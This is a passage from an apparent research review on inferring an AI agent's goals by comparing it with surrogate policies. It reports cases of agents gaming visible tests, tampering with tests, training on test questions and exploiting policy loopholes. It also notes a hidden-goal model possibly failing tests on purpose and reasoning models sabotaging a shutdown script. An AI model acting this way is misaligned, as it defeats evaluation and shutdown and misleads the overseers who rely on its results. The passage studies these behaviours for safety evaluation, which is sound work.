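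They also tested whether the change can be detected by comparing an unknown policy's action probabilities with those of a weak agent, a small network that people had judged acceptable. In the merge task with the mean-velocity proxy, the two detectors that averaged the differences ranked a harmful policy above a harmless one only 53% and 55% of the time; guessing would give 50%. A third detector, which used the range of the differences, reached 71% in the same setting and 88% in the epidemic task, but only 57% when the proxy measured velocity near the merge.

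Comparing an agent's actions with those of a baseline policy may be the wrong way to detect reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reuses the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators and finds that, in the diabetes case, keeping the agent's action probabilities close to the baseline's does not prevent reward hacking. The situations the agent reaches are a better indicator, because small differences in dosing can add up to a very different course of treatment.

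### Later evidence on capability and reward hacking

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reproduces the highway result, in which the mean-velocity reward leads self-driving cars to block the on-ramp. The evidence on whether more capable language models do more reward hacking is mixed. In one environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the rate of reward hacking rose with model size, from 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

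In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in programming. They gave agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database, each with a specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results. Even the strongest had some gap, which more attempts at a solution did not reliably remove.

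Zhao and colleagues interpret any gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests, since the specification already required everything in the hidden ones. Some agents plainly did, including one that produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. But an agent that sincerely tries to build a database and cannot make its parts work together would also show a gap, so the trend may partly reflect skill. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

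For an investigator choosing surrogates, the kind of exploitation matters as much as the rate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression as models become more capable. In this progression, models first produce superficial features that earn high scores, such as long answers, then fabricate reasoning and manipulate the evaluator, and eventually tamper with the tests themselves. If a surrogate can only write longer answers, the investigator can't learn from its behavior that a stronger agent with the same goal might edit the tests.

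Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give an extreme example of this difference in capability. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, so no one could infer a goal from its behavior. A superintelligent robot would reshape its surroundings to suit whatever reward function it had. Their theorems concern catastrophic outcomes, but the example also shows why differences between goals may show only when agents are competent.

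### Predicting the moves and predicting the outcome

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives a general argument that a weaker observer should expect such surprises. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves. They could still predict that it would try to win, and they became more confident of the result as it became stronger. *Vingean uncertainty* is this combination of less confidence about an agent's actions and more confidence about their outcome.

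A thought experiment shows why this matters for Bayes' rule. An observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make next, and a second player chooses its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. An unexpected move by Deep Blue probably reflects something the observer missed, whereas the same move by the random player is probably a blunder.

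A surrogate comparison that multiplies the probabilities of individual actions can't distinguish a brilliant move from a blunder if the surrogate policy is equally unlikely to make either, so both count equally against the goal.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which is by definition more intelligent than any person. The proof rules out only perfect prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can still be better than chance.

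A reader of the Arbital entry correctly objects that people could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. This would not solve the investigator's problem, which is the lack of a version of the target with a known goal. The investigator can already find out what the target does by running it.

### How much remains predictable

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) measures how often weaker chess programs choose the same move as Stockfish, a leading engine. Several of these programs had Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, between 1,028 and 1,521, while Stockfish was rated 2,689. They chose Stockfish's move in 21% to 40% of positions. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so random guessing would match about 3% of the time. By the usual Elo formula, even the best of these programs would score only about one point in 800 games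 against Stockfish. Stockfish would therefore be nearly certain to win, but using one of these programs to predict its moves would give the wrong move in most positions.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, came close to testing the argument directly. They trained networks on 15 billion examples to predict how Stockfish values each move, then had the networks play the move with the highest predicted value. Larger networks played better, but the largest was rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711. At that difference, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish, so its remaining errors evidently hurt its results in games.

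Human experts have similar trouble with moves outside their usual style. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters tried positions chosen to illustrate ideas more typical of the chess program AlphaZero than of human play. They matched its move in 0%, 33%, 25% and 38% of positions at first, and in 42%, 58%, 42% and 44% of new positions after studying its analysis. These figures are rough because each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, but they suggest that an observer can learn some of a stronger agent's methods from examples. In one position, the grandmaster tried to win by developing a bishop in the natural way, while AlphaZero tried to win by first using the bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move.

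Vinge's Principle does not apply where the observer can work out perfect play. A person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can anticipate a perfect player, and a search algorithm can find the shortest route through a small maze. Simple tests are therefore safer for comparing an agent with surrogate policies, provided the agent can only take actions that are in the rules. The stalled plane in Riverraid shows that a simulator can allow other actions.

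In harder settings, partial prediction may be the best possible. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if past behavior rules out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if it rules out all but one.

### Surprises from agents that are weaker overall

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains why a surrogate stronger than the target may still be unsafe, although the argument from chess might suggest otherwise. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if an observer cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. Superior intelligence is one cause, but a less competent agent can also surprise an observer by searching options the observer never considers. In the strong form, the agent relies on facts the observer lacks, so the observer would not recognize the strategy as a good one even after seeing it. Someone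 from the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water but would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) provides some evidence that the strongest available surrogate will not necessarily find everything a weaker target finds. The paper examines 252 solutions by AI agents to machine-learning research problems. Manual review found three novel approaches, from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which was among the highest-performing models. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Another 16 solutions exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, so agents that departed from standard methods were more often exploiting a loophole than finding a new approach.

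Model families also differ in how they reward hack. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) groups 36 instances of reward hacking by six models according to the rule each one broke. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24, and in 22 of those the agent wrote training data based on test questions. OpenAI's GPT models accounted for four, and in three of those the agent repeated a run with different random seeds and kept the best result. A surrogate from one family might correctly predict that a target from another will pursue a high score, but fail to predict which method it will use.

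### Unlisted routes in language-model agents

Anthropic documented a clear case in the 2025 system card for its language model Claude Opus 4.5. In the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, the model acts as a customer service agent and has to follow a written policy. This policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, so the benchmark's correct response is to refuse them.

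Opus 4.5 found two ways to help anyway. It sometimes canceled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. In other runs, it used a permitted upgrade to move the customer from basic economy to a higher cabin, where the policy allowed flight changes, and then changed the flight. The benchmark marked these runs as failures.

The original scores did not show what had happened, because Opus 4.5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the increase.

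Suppose an investigator had compared only two candidate goals, following the airline's policy and pleasing the customer regardless of policy. The result would seem to favor the second, because a surrogate for that goal makes the change and a surrogate for the first refuses. A third goal, helping the customer as far as the policy's wording allows, fits the evidence better. Opus 4.5 checked the steps against the policy in its written reasoning, and it stopped making the change when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. A model trying to please the customer regardless of policy would have had no reason to stop.

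Anthropic's own documents differ in tone on whether this was good behavior. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the cabin upgrade legitimate and presents it as creative problem solving, but adds that similar ingenuity could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The system card describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

Other unlisted routes are shortcuts around the intended work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that measured the remaining difference between its image and the target, then wrote a special case for particular pixels in one row. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) mentions one that "reproduced" a figure from a scientific paper by reading text files instead of running the required scripts.

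An agent that takes a shortcut may still be able to do the task properly. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions. The model still answered 8 of those 11 problems correctly after Anthropic removed the leaked material. An unexpected strategy also does not, by itself, reveal a new goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that such a strategy may satisfy both the formal criterion and the designers' intentions, or it may exploit something the designers left out.

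### Correct answers that looked like errors

An observer can also mistake superior skill for incompetence. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. They first judged that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made several errors. When they rechecked these with the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

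Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked physicists to audit questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For three benchmarks based on public sources, the question, the reference answer or the grader was wrong in 148 of 152 cases. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because its reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

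An investigator who trusted the original marks would have underestimated both models' skill. If a model had solved similar problems elsewhere, the investigator might even have mistaken its apparent failures for deliberate ones and drawn false conclusions about its goals.

A stronger agent's surprising answers can also be wrong. When Chandra and colleagues blocked GPT-6 Astra's web access, it failed three more problems, and on two of them it wrongly answered that no solution was possible.

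## Measuring what the target and the surrogates can each do

An investigator can avoid some of these misreadings by measuring skill before comparing behavior. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, recorded how often an agent set out to pursue a goal without regard for safety or feasibility, and how often it completed the task. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, completed only 21.1% and 17.7% of the tasks. The researchers attribute these low rates to limited capability, which someone who looked only at completed tasks would have mistaken for caution.

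### Tests that do not depend on the goal

Because the target's goal is unknown, a skill test should require the same skill for every candidate goal. In the locked-room example, the investigator can put the coin and the gem side by side behind one locked door. A coin-seeker and a gem-seeker then both need the key, so the test isolates skill and doesn't reveal which goal the agent has.

The investigator runs the target and all the surrogates through a series of these layouts. The success rates below are invented:

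| Position of the coin and gem | Target | Coin surrogate | Gem surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an open corridor | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Behind a locked door, agent already holds the key | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Behind a locked door, key in another room | 95% | 12% | 10% |

The investigator would have known from the last row not to rely on the gem surrogate at the junction. The coin surrogate is almost as bad with keys, but this does no harm because a coin-seeker doesn't need a key there.

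These tests assume that the target wants at least one of the objects and that it tries. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with a hidden goal might fail a test on purpose if failing served that goal. High scores in a skill profile are therefore more trustworthy than low ones, because hiding a skill is easier than faking one.

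### From separate skills to an expected score

With a language model, the investigator can also state a goal in the prompt and see how well the model pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a way to separate skill from effort in such tests. By *goal-directedness* they mean how far a model uses the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. They compute it as

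GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-use score − random score)

The actual score is the model's average on the task, and the random score is the average of an agent that picks its actions at random. The full-use score is the highest average that any policy with the model's capabilities could reach. Suppose random actions earn 10 points, full use of the model's capabilities would earn 18, and the model earns 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 10) ÷ (18 − 10), or 0.75. A perfect agent might earn 30 points, but the formula doesn't use that number, so even a weak model can have a goal-directedness of 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities.

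Nobody can observe the full-use score directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into subtasks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model can measure as often as it likes, and averaging four readings halves the typical error. The estimate takes five steps:

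1. Test the skill alone. The model's only job is to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors over many runs.
2. Take the true block heights from a run of the full task and add a randomly drawn error from step 1 to each.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest and record their true combined height. This gives one full-use result.
4. Pick two blocks at random and record their combined height. This gives one random result.
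5. Repeat 10,000 times and compare the averages with the towers that the model built.

For example, if three blocks are 9.0, 8.5 and 7.0 cm tall, errors of −0.2, −0.9 and +0.8 cm would make them look 8.8, 7.6 and 7.8 cm tall. The simulated agent would stack the first and third blocks, for a height of 16.0 cm instead of the possible 17.5 cm. This agent has the model's measuring errors but always acts on its estimates, so it works like a surrogate with the same measuring skill as the target.

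Three further tasks involve more skills. In one, the model knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers separately measure how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it works out the resulting tower heights, and how well it picks the best arrangement. Another task also requires building the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one, and the reply has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task requires all of these skills plus measuring.

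### What models did in early 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on each task and subtask. The models are now old, so the results illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

Most of the models did not fully use their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built towers that were not the best possible without measuring again.

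The separate tests also showed differences between models that did not appear in the full tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but when they also had to plan the towers, they performed no better than the other models. An investigator who had seen only the full-task results would have underestimated their building skill and might have chosen surrogates that were too weak.

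The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but it still fell well short of its full-use score. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so the shortfall might not come from a lack of effort. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings. Conversation length was therefore not the main cause of the shortfall.

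### When the estimate goes wrong

The method needs tasks that divide into subtasks, and a model that can plan how to combine them. Otherwise a lack of planning skill would look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

They also assume that a small task demands less motivation than a large one. If a model is careless even in the separate tests, its estimated full-use score will be too low and its calculated goal-directedness too high. In the earlier example, suppose the model's true full-use score is 20 rather than 18. Its goal-directedness is then 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, but the investigator still calculates 0.75 and can detect the error only if the model scores above its supposed limit of 18. An actual score of 19 would give 9 ÷ 8, or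 about 1.13, and any result reliably above 1 means the investigator has misjudged the model's skills.

The researchers excluded runs in which a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Most of these runs came from the smaller models, so excluding them probably makes those models look more capable than they are. A skill profile should count these runs as failures.

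A low result does not show what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may have trained the same models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures each block only once may be careless, or it may be skillfully pursuing brevity. To find out which, an investigator would have to add brevity to the candidate goals and test it like the others.

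### Errors that grow with difficulty

A skill profile also has to show how performance changes with difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides such a profile for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model was given a complete text map of a grid and moved toward a goal square one step at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. They generated 10 grids for each combination, ran the model 10 times on each grid, and compared every move with the optimal moves found by a search algorithm.

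The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no added walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. A perfect surrogate is probably safe to use on open grids, where the model moves just as the search algorithm would, but it would be a poor match in the densest mazes, where a third of the model's moves are mistakes.

The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes keep the difficulty the same because they preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the model's success rate or accuracy across 300 pairs of grids. The researchers conclude that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

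This kind of test could catch an agent like the one in CoinRun that learned to run right, since a mirrored level would put the coin on the left. But averaging over random grids can hide such a habit. If the goal is on the left in half the original grids, a tendency to go right hurts in those grids and helps in the rest, and reflection only swaps the two halves. An investigator who suspects a directional preference should compare performance on grids with the goal on the left to performance on grids with the goal on the right.

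Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small network that reads information from another network's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed grid, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the right goal but representing the grid incorrectly. This evidence is indirect because the probe identified only about 70% to 75% of cells correctly, so some errors in the reconstruction may come from the probe itself.

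Skill on visible grids is also weak evidence of skill on partly hidden ones. When the researchers hid the cells the agent had not yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. An investigator who expected competent exploration might have mistaken the backtracking for interest in something along the way.

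### The key that opened nothing

In another experiment, the researchers put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Seventy-five percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

The second figure is less striking than it sounds. In these grids, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal, so only about 2% of all its moves went out of the way toward the key. A random wrong move would also bring the agent closer to the key some of the time.

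Everitt and colleagues' formula helps to judge whether collecting the key was the model's goal. Each run scores 1 if the model picks up the key. The runs with a door show that it can do so practically every time, so the full-use score is about 1, but the actual score is 0.17. Even if a random agent never found the key, the model's goal-directedness toward it would be only 0.17, so collecting the key was clearly not the model's main goal.

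A slight preference for keys is harder to rule out, because fetching the key usually takes extra steps and the model had instructions to use as few as possible. The researchers therefore built a maze with two equally short paths and put a useless key on one of them. An agent with even a slight preference for keys should nearly always take that path. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, but it also failed to reach the goal in 28.6% of them, so poor navigation may account for some of the missed keys. The researchers don't report how often the model took the same path when the key was absent, so the strength of its preference is uncertain.

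They suspect a distraction, since keys usually mean progress in games and the model may have learned that association in training. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained that keys open doors and that the agent must fetch the key first if a door blocks its path, even when there was no door. An investigator could remove these instructions or give the key an unfamiliar name. If the model then stopped pursuing the key, the wording would have caused the attraction. If it kept collecting the object and accepted longer and longer detours to reach it, a goal would be the better explanation.

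### Erratic and systematic errors

A single run cannot show whether a mistake was a slip or a habit. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on each question and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

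Averaging several answers reduces the erratic part of a model's error. When the researchers averaged E answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on a set of science questions, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. An investigator who compares the average behavior of a target and a surrogate over many runs is therefore mostly comparing their systematic tendencies.

Hägele and colleagues' main finding is that errors become more erratic the longer a model reasons or the more actions it takes, which they observed in science questions, programming and safety questionnaires. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, and the LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that experiments which group questions by reasoning length are not enough to establish the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing runs on the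 same question. Runs with longer-than-median reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Model size had a mixed effect. As models grew, their errors on easy questions became less erratic, while on the hardest questions the erratic share tended to stay the same or rise.

The share can mislead when two agents differ in skill. Suppose that one agent opens a door in 9 of 10 runs and another in 1 of 10, and that success scores 1 and failure 0:

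| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

The two agents are equally variable, but the skilled one has nine times the error-incoherence because its variance is divided by a much smaller total error. On a pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) report in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size on Hägele and colleagues' data. A skill profile should therefore list bias and variance separately.

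Dividing an agent's error into bias and variance doesn't show whether the agent lacks a skill or has a different goal. An agent that doesn't know what a key does, or can plan only a few steps ahead, may make the same mistake every time, and all of its error is then bias. Hägele and colleagues come close to treating variance as a lack of skill and bias as a sign of a different goal when they describe bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. They do divide bias further, into failure to meet the training objective and flaws in the objective itself, but a lack of skill and a misgeneralized goal both belong to the first part. Testing the skill alone is more informative. If the agent still ignores the key when both objects are behind the door, it probably lacks the skill. If it fetches the key there but not when only the gem is locked away, it probably doesn't care much about the gem.

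Graham and colleagues identify two causes of variance other than clumsiness: the question may be ambiguous, or the model may be indifferent between the answers. They mention a test in which reasoning models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. The behavior largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. As an example of possible indifference, they cite a forced-choice survey in which GPT-4o picked the neutral option in every comparison once the survey offered one.

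Graham and colleagues then wrote 175 questions meant to make either cause unlikely, and asked each model every question 20 times. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. Narrowly fine-tuned models contradicted themselves much more, and a few had also lost some mathematical skill.

In a coin-and-gem test, a target that takes the coin in half the runs and the gem in the other half may be navigating badly, or it may have no preference between them. The investigator can run it with only the coin present and then with only the gem. If it reaches each one reliably, lack of preference is the more likely explanation.

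With language models, test results also vary with the wording of the test. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether models' probability estimates are consistent with one another, asks some of its questions in three wordings. An inconsistency that changes with the wording is probably noise, while one that stays the same under all three comes from the model's judgment. An investigator can likewise repeat skill tests in several wordings to separate noise from the model's actual skill.

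### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measurement of this kind is objective. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and choosing a different model would change the score.

Much of the argument rests on the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by swapping or moving the cheese, but can always describe the goal more finely. In a second example, two mice compete for the cheese. If one moves away from it, the other cannot tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Working this out requires reasoning about what each mouse believes about the other,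 and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

They also doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, since the networks were very simple and the classifier used raw weights instead of the activity that the GPT-OSS-20B probe used. It does show that two systems can do the same job without obvious internal similarities.

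Part of the objection has an answer. Testing each mouse's sense of smell alone would make it easier to recognize a bluff. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory handle cases where an agent cannot affect the outcome. If there is no cheese in the maze, for example, a mouse using all its skills earns no more than one moving at random. The formula then gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so it correctly produces no result.

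Fine distinctions between goals are also less of a problem for a surrogate comparison than for an absolute measure, because the investigator only has to decide between the goals on a list and can ignore any distinction that would not affect behavior in the situations of interest. But the investigator chooses the list and the situations, so the result still depends on those choices. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions prominently and use them only in suitable settings.

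They instead propose watching agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can study features such as persistence without attributing intentions. They acknowledge the convincing objection that people's uses of AI agents keep changing, so a simulation built around current uses may not reflect future ones.

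## Checking whether a predicted difference comes from the goals or from weak surrogates

A skill profile can show that a surrogate is weak, but not whether the weakness affects a particular test. At the junction with the locked room, the size of the predicted difference didn't show this either. Four checks can help trace a predicted difference to its cause. They are most needed for the tests that look best, because a test chosen for large disagreement is more likely to contain a surrogate's error.

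### Score every surrogate under every candidate reward

Suppose a large maze holds many coins and gems, and each episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The investigator records what each surrogate collects and scores the same runs under both reward functions. These average scores are invented:

| | Score under the coin reward | Score under the gem reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin surrogate | 80 | 40 |
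| Gem surrogate | 20 | 35 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, since two reward functions may use different units. The coin surrogate incidentally earns 40 on gems, while the gem surrogate earns only 35. A competent gem-seeker could earn at least 40 by copying the coin surrogate's moves, so the gem surrogate does not represent competent pursuit of gems.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe such a case in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). Their simulated bird searched three corridors for worms but could see a worm only when on the same square. A bird that planned only to eat worms ate about 0.000009 worms per step, while one that moved at random ate 0.006 and one rewarded mainly for doing things it had not done recently ate 0.0745. An investigator who used the first bird as the surrogate for "wants worms" would have badly misjudged how a competent worm-seeker behaves.

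Similar upsets were common in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which trains simulated two-legged walkers, each on its own obstacle course. POET regularly tries the other walkers on each course. In three runs of about 19,000 such contests each, another walker beat the course's own walker 49% to 54% of the time. The rate for any single rival is lower, because up to 19 others competed in each contest and some had extra training on the new course first. The walkers also had different courses but the same reward, so the comparison with candidate goals is loose.

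This check takes little compute because it needs no new training. For ten candidate goals, the investigator runs ten surrogates and calculates 100 scores from the recordings. Most of the compute goes to running enough episodes. If scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the gap of 5 points has a standard error of 2.8 after 100 episodes per surrogate and 1.4 after 400.

A surrogate that fails the check is certainly weak, but one that passes may also be weak. For example, the gem surrogate at the junction rarely gets into the locked room, but it would pass because the coin surrogate never tries to get in and so has a lower gem score.

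### Train each surrogate at several budgets

If two surrogates differ because one of them is badly trained, more training should shrink the difference. If they differ because their goals require different behavior, the difference should persist or grow. The following predicted differences are invented:

| Training steps | 1 million | 4 million | 16 million | 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
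| Test 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

On Test 1, the difference almost disappears as the surrogates improve, which suggests that it came from their incompetence. On Test 2, the surrogates behave alike at first because neither can do much. As they improve, the difference grows and then levels off, which suggests that it comes from the goals.

The direction of the difference matters as well as its size. Suppose that with more training the gem surrogate at the junction learns about keys, and its probability of going right rises from 0.20 to 0.45, 0.75 and 0.95, while the coin surrogate's stays at 0.60. A right turn is then evidence for the coin at the smallest training budget and for the gem at the largest. An investigator who tried only those two budgets and compared the sizes of the differences, 0.40 and 0.35, might miss this reversal and conclude that the prediction was stable.

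Training separate surrogates at these four budgets takes 85 million steps per goal, a third more than the largest budget alone. Adding a fifth point at 256 million steps would quadruple that total. For some agents, the investigator can vary skill with less compute by changing how far ahead the agent searches. *PureTD* (2026) reports that the error rate of one backgammon program fell from 0.80 with no look-ahead to 0.40 and then 0.29 as the search deepened, with no retraining.

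A surrogate can also stop improving long before it is competent. One POET walker learned to move across flat ground without fully standing up. Another 3,000 rounds of training made no substantial difference, and the walker's final score was 309. A copy of the walker had learned to stand and jump on a course with stumps. When POET moved this copy back to flat ground and continued training it, its score reached 349.

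New walkers did worse on harder courses. They were trained directly on three courses that POET's own walkers had solved, with five attempts per course. Their best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, well short of the 230 required for a solution. The reward favored moving forward but deducted 100 points for a fall, so these walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles. An investigator using them as surrogates would predict that an agent with this reward stands still at a wide gap, whereas a competent agent jumps across. Repeating the training from new random starting points would not have exposed the error.

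Starting a surrogate from a policy trained on something else can help it escape such a trap, but this takes more computation. A full POET run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. Comparing surrogates across a series of budgets cannot reveal an abrupt change in behavior beyond the largest surrogate, like the one on the highway on-ramp.

### Add control tests on which every goal calls for the same action

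In a *control test*, all the candidate goals call for the same action, so any disagreement must come from something other than the goals. The maze layouts that put the coin and the gem side by side to measure skill can serve as controls. The tests of interest are *discriminating tests*, in which the goals call for different actions.

Suppose the target disagrees with the gem surrogate on 30% of the discriminating tests. Taken alone, this looks like evidence that the target doesn't want the gem. But if the two also disagree on 25% of the control tests, only 5 percentage points are left for the goal to explain. (These figures are invented too.)

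The subtraction assumes that the two sets of tests are equally difficult, so that differences in skill cause the same rate of disagreement in both. If the discriminating mazes are harder and skill alone would produce 30% disagreement there, the goal explains none of it. If they are easier and skill would produce only 10%, the goal explains the other 20 points. The safest way to match difficulty is to build the tests in pairs that use the same maze and differ only in the position of one object.

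Even with equal difficulty, subtraction can understate the effect of the goal. Where there are only two actions, a mistake can cancel out a difference in goals, as when a target that wants the coin blunders toward the gem and so agrees with the gem surrogate. If mistakes are independent of goals, a difference in goals that matters on 10% of tests raises disagreement from 25% to only 30%:

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30

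The investigator also needs many tests to measure such a small remainder. With 100 tests of each kind, its standard error is about 6 points, which is larger than the remainder. With 1,000 of each, it is about 2 points. The check therefore takes a lot of resources if each run of the target does.

Epidemiologists use the same idea to detect bias in studies of treatments and exposures. A *negative control* can be an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that is open to the same bias as the outcome of interest. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to specify the source of the bias and its expected direction in advance. In a surrogate comparison, the shared source of bias is the skill that the surrogate may lack. A good control for the junction would therefore put both objects behind the locked door. An open corridor would be a poor control because it does not involve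 a key.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that these controls can miss a bias and can also raise false alarms. A false alarm could occur here if the target has a goal that is not on the list, such as avoiding dark rooms, and so disagrees with the surrogates on control tests for reasons unrelated to skill. A bias could be missed if the investigator only compares the surrogates with each other, so the target has to be run on the control tests too. At the locked door, for example, the coin and gem surrogates would agree almost perfectly because neither can use keys.

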